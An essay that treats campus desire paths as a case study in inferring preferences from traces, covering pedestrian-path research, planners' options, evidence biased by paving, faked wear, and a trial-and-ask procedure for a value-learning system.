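In *Exploratory Analysis of Revealed Pedestrian Paths as Cues for Designing Pedestrian Infrastructure*, Coutts, Wenger and Duncan (2019) used aerial photography to inventory the desire paths on Florida State University's campus, compared data from 2013 and 2018, and surveyed people who used the paths. Over those five years, planners made many of the informal paths official. Walkers said they took the paths mainly for efficiency, but not at the expense of their safety at night.

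Photographs could not have revealed that second finding, because daytime and night-time trips wear down the same strip. If the campus planner paved the students' strip without lighting it, people might abandon it at dusk. The survey covered only people who used the paths, so it can't show what kept others away. The inventory shows how often planners chose to pave, but not whether paving was the right choice.

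Saxena, Rashidi and colleagues (2020), in *Pedestrian Characteristics That Favor Desire Lines Despite Closure*, surveyed pedestrians in Sydney at a site with a paved path and a shorter, unpaved desire line. They ran the survey while both were open, immediately after the desire line closed, and several months later. The number of people using the closed line rose fourfold between the second survey and the third.

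A fourfold rise in use after a closure doesn't necessarily mean that use has returned to its old level. Suppose 100 people a day took the line before the closure and 10 just after it. If use then rose to 40, the closure would still be keeping 60 people a day off the line, though a planner who counted only in the first week would have put the figure at 90.

Saxena and colleagues then fitted a latent class model to the answers from the third stage. The model sorts people into hidden groups that choose differently, as the methods that cluster people by reward do, but it also uses their personal characteristics. One group, 40 percent of the pedestrians, strongly tended to take the closed line. Young people, fit people and graduates were more inclined to take it.

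Continued use of a route after it is closed is therefore no better a measure of need than the length of a detour. The unpaved track was uneven, and slippery when wet, which would put off people who found walking hard.

Yazdani, Irannezhad and Rashidi (2023), in *Desire Lines User Behaviour Research*, found a similar pattern at two Melbourne tram stops, where taking the direct line meant crossing the road away from the safe route. Surveyors recorded 4,544 pedestrian observations in one week of 2023. Men, younger people and people with higher incomes were more likely to take the direct line.

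### Choosing a response

A planner who finds a worn path has at least five options.

| Response | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pave it | Demand is heavy and likely to last, and the route suits other people too | The paving spoils the ground for those who use it differently |
| Block it | The path is dangerous or does damage that won't heal | People go round the barrier, or lose a route they need |
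| Offer a better route | People care about the destination more than the exact line | The new route is too long, or some people can't use it |
| Ask first | The trace fits several explanations that call for different actions | Some people don't answer, or the question omits what they want |
| Leave it alone | The harm is small, or the pattern is still changing | People who can't cross rough ground stay shut out |

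Paving can protect the ground beside a path. *Pedestrian Planning on College Campuses* (Holmes, Huynh and Millard-Ball, 2018), a study of 18 North American campuses, reports that Cornell University had paved some unofficial paths to limit environmental damage. Cornell treats these as secondary routes and reserves "primary" for paths that carry more people and comply with disability law. The distinction is useful because an unofficial path can be too steep for a wheelchair even after it is paved.

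Too much paving can also spoil a lawn. *Desire paths and college campus design*, an article in the building trade publication BD+C, warns that it can leave a "fractured field" that causes more complaints than the missing path did. Some of those complaints would come from residents who like to sit on unbroken grass.

Students leaving Erickson Hall at Michigan State used to cross the road anywhere to reach a bus stop, despite a nearby crosswalk, so the university put up a post and chain to steer them to the crosswalk. Earlier landscape architects had also used a chain to close a desire path across a lawn elsewhere on campus. Troost thought this was a mistake, and the university took the chain away and laid a walkway in 2023. The barrier near Erickson Hall kept people away from cars, while the one on the lawn mainly kept them off grass.

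Work on a better route can start quickly. In 2021, building work and a change in parking sent more students along a campus road at Virginia Tech, the Radford News Journal reported. The university had an asphalt path under construction within weeks. Demand caused by building work may end when the work does, so an interim path made more sense than a permanent one. However, Virginia Tech (2021) acknowledged that some slopes were slightly too steep for the path to be truly accessible.

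Leaving a path alone costs nothing and lets it move as people's habits change. This is sensible for the faint line to the laundry until the planner knows who uses it. It would be a bad choice for the wheelchair users, because waiting won't make their wishes any more visible.

#### Fragile and dangerous ground

Some paths show real demand that should not decide what planners do. Suppose 500 people a day save a minute each by crossing a fast road, and each crossing carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. In a year of 200 working days they make 100,000 crossings and save about 1,700 hours, and on average one person dies every ten years. In about nine years out of ten nobody dies, and the worn verge looks like the work of people who know the crossing is safe, although no single walker could learn the risk from experience.

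The planner can still use the trace to find out where people are trying to go, and could then move the crosswalk to the worn spot or shorten the wait at the lights. Yazdani and colleagues note that many of Melbourne's signals change too rarely, which delays the crowds around stations. Their results, which rest partly on answers to hypothetical scenarios, suggest that countdown signals, cameras and clearer markings would lead more people to cross safely. They excluded one cold, windy day at one site from their analysis because unsafe crossing had risen sharply. Excluding it is reasonable for estimating ordinary behaviour, but a planner trying to prevent accidents should study that day most closely.

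On fragile ground, much of the harm falls on people and wildlife that had no part in making the path. A U.S. Forest Service worker, commenting on the 99% Invisible article, explains that unofficial trails are often too steep or cross soil that is already eroding, and that the trouble starts when thousands of people keep using them. If a dune plant can't recover from trampling, the number of walkers measures damage as well as demand. A boardwalk may serve walkers while preventing the harm. If nothing can do both, the planner can justifiably close the path, however popular it is.

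Closing a path is much harder to justify when people have no other way through. Blocking the cleaners' path along the main road would keep them off the dangerous verge, but they could no longer walk to work. The planner should provide a pavement or a bus first.

#### Asking

Designers can ask people about routes directly. BD+C describes a survey at one college that drew attention to a busy north–south route along a road, and the designers turned the road into a pedestrian promenade. The University of Washington's *My Places Survey Final Report* describes a larger exercise, in which people placed more than 37,150 icons and routes on a campus map.

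Only about a tenth of participants came to the Washington campus less than three days a week. People who stay away from a campus because of its problems are unlikely to fill in its map. Holmes and colleagues recommend involving nearby residents as well as students and staff, and having students walk the routes to look for problems.

### How acting changes the evidence

About ten years before the 2023 article, an administrator at Michigan State asked whether the university needed all the walkways in the oldest part of its campus. Troost's team studied the traffic with video and photographs and found very few walkways the university could do without. That is a good reason to keep them but weak evidence that the original students had found the best routes, because most people will use a paved path if it goes roughly the right way.

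Suppose students can take either of two shortcuts, X and Y, across another lawn. A planner paves X, and paving is worth 3 units of reward to each student. If the students had no preference between the routes, the Boltzmann formula predicts that 95 percent will now use X. If they already preferred X by 1 unit, it predicts 98 percent. The path is busy in both cases, so the planner may conclude that she chose well. Before the paving, the predictions were 50 and 73 percent, so a count then would have easily distinguished the two cases. If she had paved Y instead, Y would probably have looked like the right choice.

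She can avoid this by testing the surface separately from the route. She lays temporary mats on X for a week, then moves them to Y, and repeats the swap several times. If p is the students' preference for X and s is the value of the mats, then

ln(odds of choosing X) = p + s, with the mats on X

ln(odds of choosing X) = p − s, with the mats on Y

Suppose 98 percent choose X in the first case and 12 percent in the second. The left-hand sides are then about 4 and −2. Their average, 1, is the preference for X, and half their difference, 3, is the value of the mats. The grass needs time to recover between swaps, or wear from one week will attract walkers in the next.

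A value-learning system that recommends videos has the same problem whenever it learns from clicks on items that it placed at the top of the page. It should record what it displayed, and its behaviour model should include how the display affects clicks. If it treats every click as a free choice, each round of training will make its earlier guesses look better than they were.

#### Manufactured traces

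People who know that traces count can produce them on purpose. In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert released a video of himself pulling a handcart through nearly empty streets with 99 second-hand phones in it, all running Google Maps. On the map, the streets turned from green to red, the colour for a traffic jam. A crowd of slow phones usually means a line of slow cars, but these phones were all in one cart. Drivers who saw the red line had a reason to go another way, which would have left fewer fast-moving cars on the street to correct the map.

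Wear on grass is also easy to fake. Suppose the planner announces that she will pave whatever is worn by June. Even a tough grassland in Cole's trials began to lose significant cover after 1,600 passes. If a crossing takes a minute, twelve students walking back and forth could make that many passes in a little over two hours. They may sincerely want a path, but the worn ground would reflect how well they had organised and make them seem far more numerous than they are. Residents could respond by reseeding the strip at night.

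A second measure makes a faked path easier to catch. If the grass wears away over one weekend while the number of people entering the library stays the same, the planner should be suspicious. She could also collect her evidence before telling anyone, but people can't object to a method they don't know about. It would be fairer to announce that worn ground will lead her to ask questions but won't settle what she builds. Faking a path would then get the students only a conversation they could have had anyway.

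### A procedure for asking and trying

A value-learning system can guard against many of these mistakes by considering several explanations, finding a decision for which they imply different choices, and asking the people affected. It should then prefer a reversible trial, decide in advance what would count as failure, and measure the effects on each group.

Suppose the campus gives such a system the results of the planner's interviews. Two doubts remain about the edge route. Students may keep cutting across the grass, in which case the residents would lose the unbroken lawn that made the route worth 2 units to each of them. And a high kerb may stop the wheelchair users at the bus stop, so that the edge route is worth only 1 unit to each of them instead of 10. The edge route's total is then:

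| | Wheelchair users get through | The kerb stops them |
|---|---|---|
| Students switch to the edge route | 2,800 | 1,900 |
| Students keep crossing the grass | 2,200 | 1,300 |

Paving the diagonal gives 1,900 in every case. Suppose the system puts the chance of a kerb problem at 20 percent. It would then expect 2,620 from the edge route if it learned that students would switch, and 2,020 if it learned that they wouldn't. Both are more than 1,900, so learning whether students would switch could not change its choice.

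Information about the kerb could change the decision. If the two possibilities for the students are equally likely, the edge route averages 2,500 when wheelchair users get through and 1,600 when they don't. Without checking the kerb, the system would build the edge route and expect 2,320. If it checked first, it could switch to the diagonal in the bad case and expect 2,380, so the check is worth up to 60 units. More data about the students is worth nothing for this decision, but a system that learned mainly from visible traces would probably study them instead of the kerb.

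These figures are based only on totals. If everyone is guaranteed a way to the library, a failed check would rule out the diagonal as well, and the right response would be to lower the kerb. The system should also reserve some probability for explanations it hasn't included, because the real obstacle might be a locked gate that nobody mentioned.

#### Asking before building

The planner could settle the question of the kerb by spending an afternoon at the bus stop with several wheelchair users. She should then put the whole plan to all three groups and include "leave the lawn as it is" as an option, so that she doesn't repeat Oregon's mistake of consulting people only about the design. She should also ask the students why they cross, in case some are only avoiding a flooded pavement.

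#### A trial with an end date

Universities already test surfaces before they commit to them. Virginia Tech (2015) laid 14 materials, all meant to meet accessibility rules, on two of its worn routes and invited comments in September, winter and spring. Asking in several seasons was wise. But a trial on the lawn has to test the route itself, and this poll covered only materials, for routes that stayed where earlier students had worn them.

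The planner could lay firm mats along the edge route for one term, with a temporary ramp at the kerb, and tell everyone about it. Several months would be better, because the Sydney counts show how much behaviour can change after the first week. The trial also needs an end date. Virginia Tech described its 2014 asphalt as a temporary fix, but the Associated Press (2017) reported that officials were still seeking a new look for the field.

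Mats are easy to take up, but some people may find it hard to do without them. A wheelchair user who has arranged her classes around the library would lose more when the trial ended than she gained when it started. Before the trial begins, the planner should promise that anyone who would lose access will get notice and another way in.

The groups should also agree beforehand on what would count as failure. They might choose these limits:

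- Wheelchair users make fewer than ten library visits a day in the last month.
- More than a third of students' trips still cross the grass.
- The number of people sitting on the lawn on dry afternoons falls by more than a fifth.
- The mats injure somebody, in which case the trial stops at once.

Without such limits, nearly any result can look like a success. Six library visits a day would be disappointing, but someone who wanted to build the route could truthfully report that visits had risen from zero. For the same reason, a system that proposed the route should not be able to change the limits after seeing the results.

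The planner shouldn't automatically return to the diagonal after a failure. If few wheelchair users come, the planner should find out whether the mats were too soft, the door was too heavy, or people hadn't heard about the route.

#### Results for each group

A campus-wide average could show an improvement even if the mats are hard to push a wheelchair across, because small gains for the students and residents could outweigh the loss to the people who most needed the route.

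The planner therefore needs separate results for wheelchair users, and with only a hundred of them, she can try to ask them all. She can also measure effort directly. The U.S. Access Board, a federal agency, describes tests in which people with and without disabilities walked or wheeled across different surfaces to compare the energy each surface required. Counts from a similar lawn without mats would help her separate the effect of the trial from the effect of a wet spring.

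If the trial stays within its limits, the planner can pave the edge route and keep counting for at least another year. The system should store the paving date with the counts, because later traffic will show how people use the campus with the edge route paved and will be poor evidence of which route they would have chosen otherwise.
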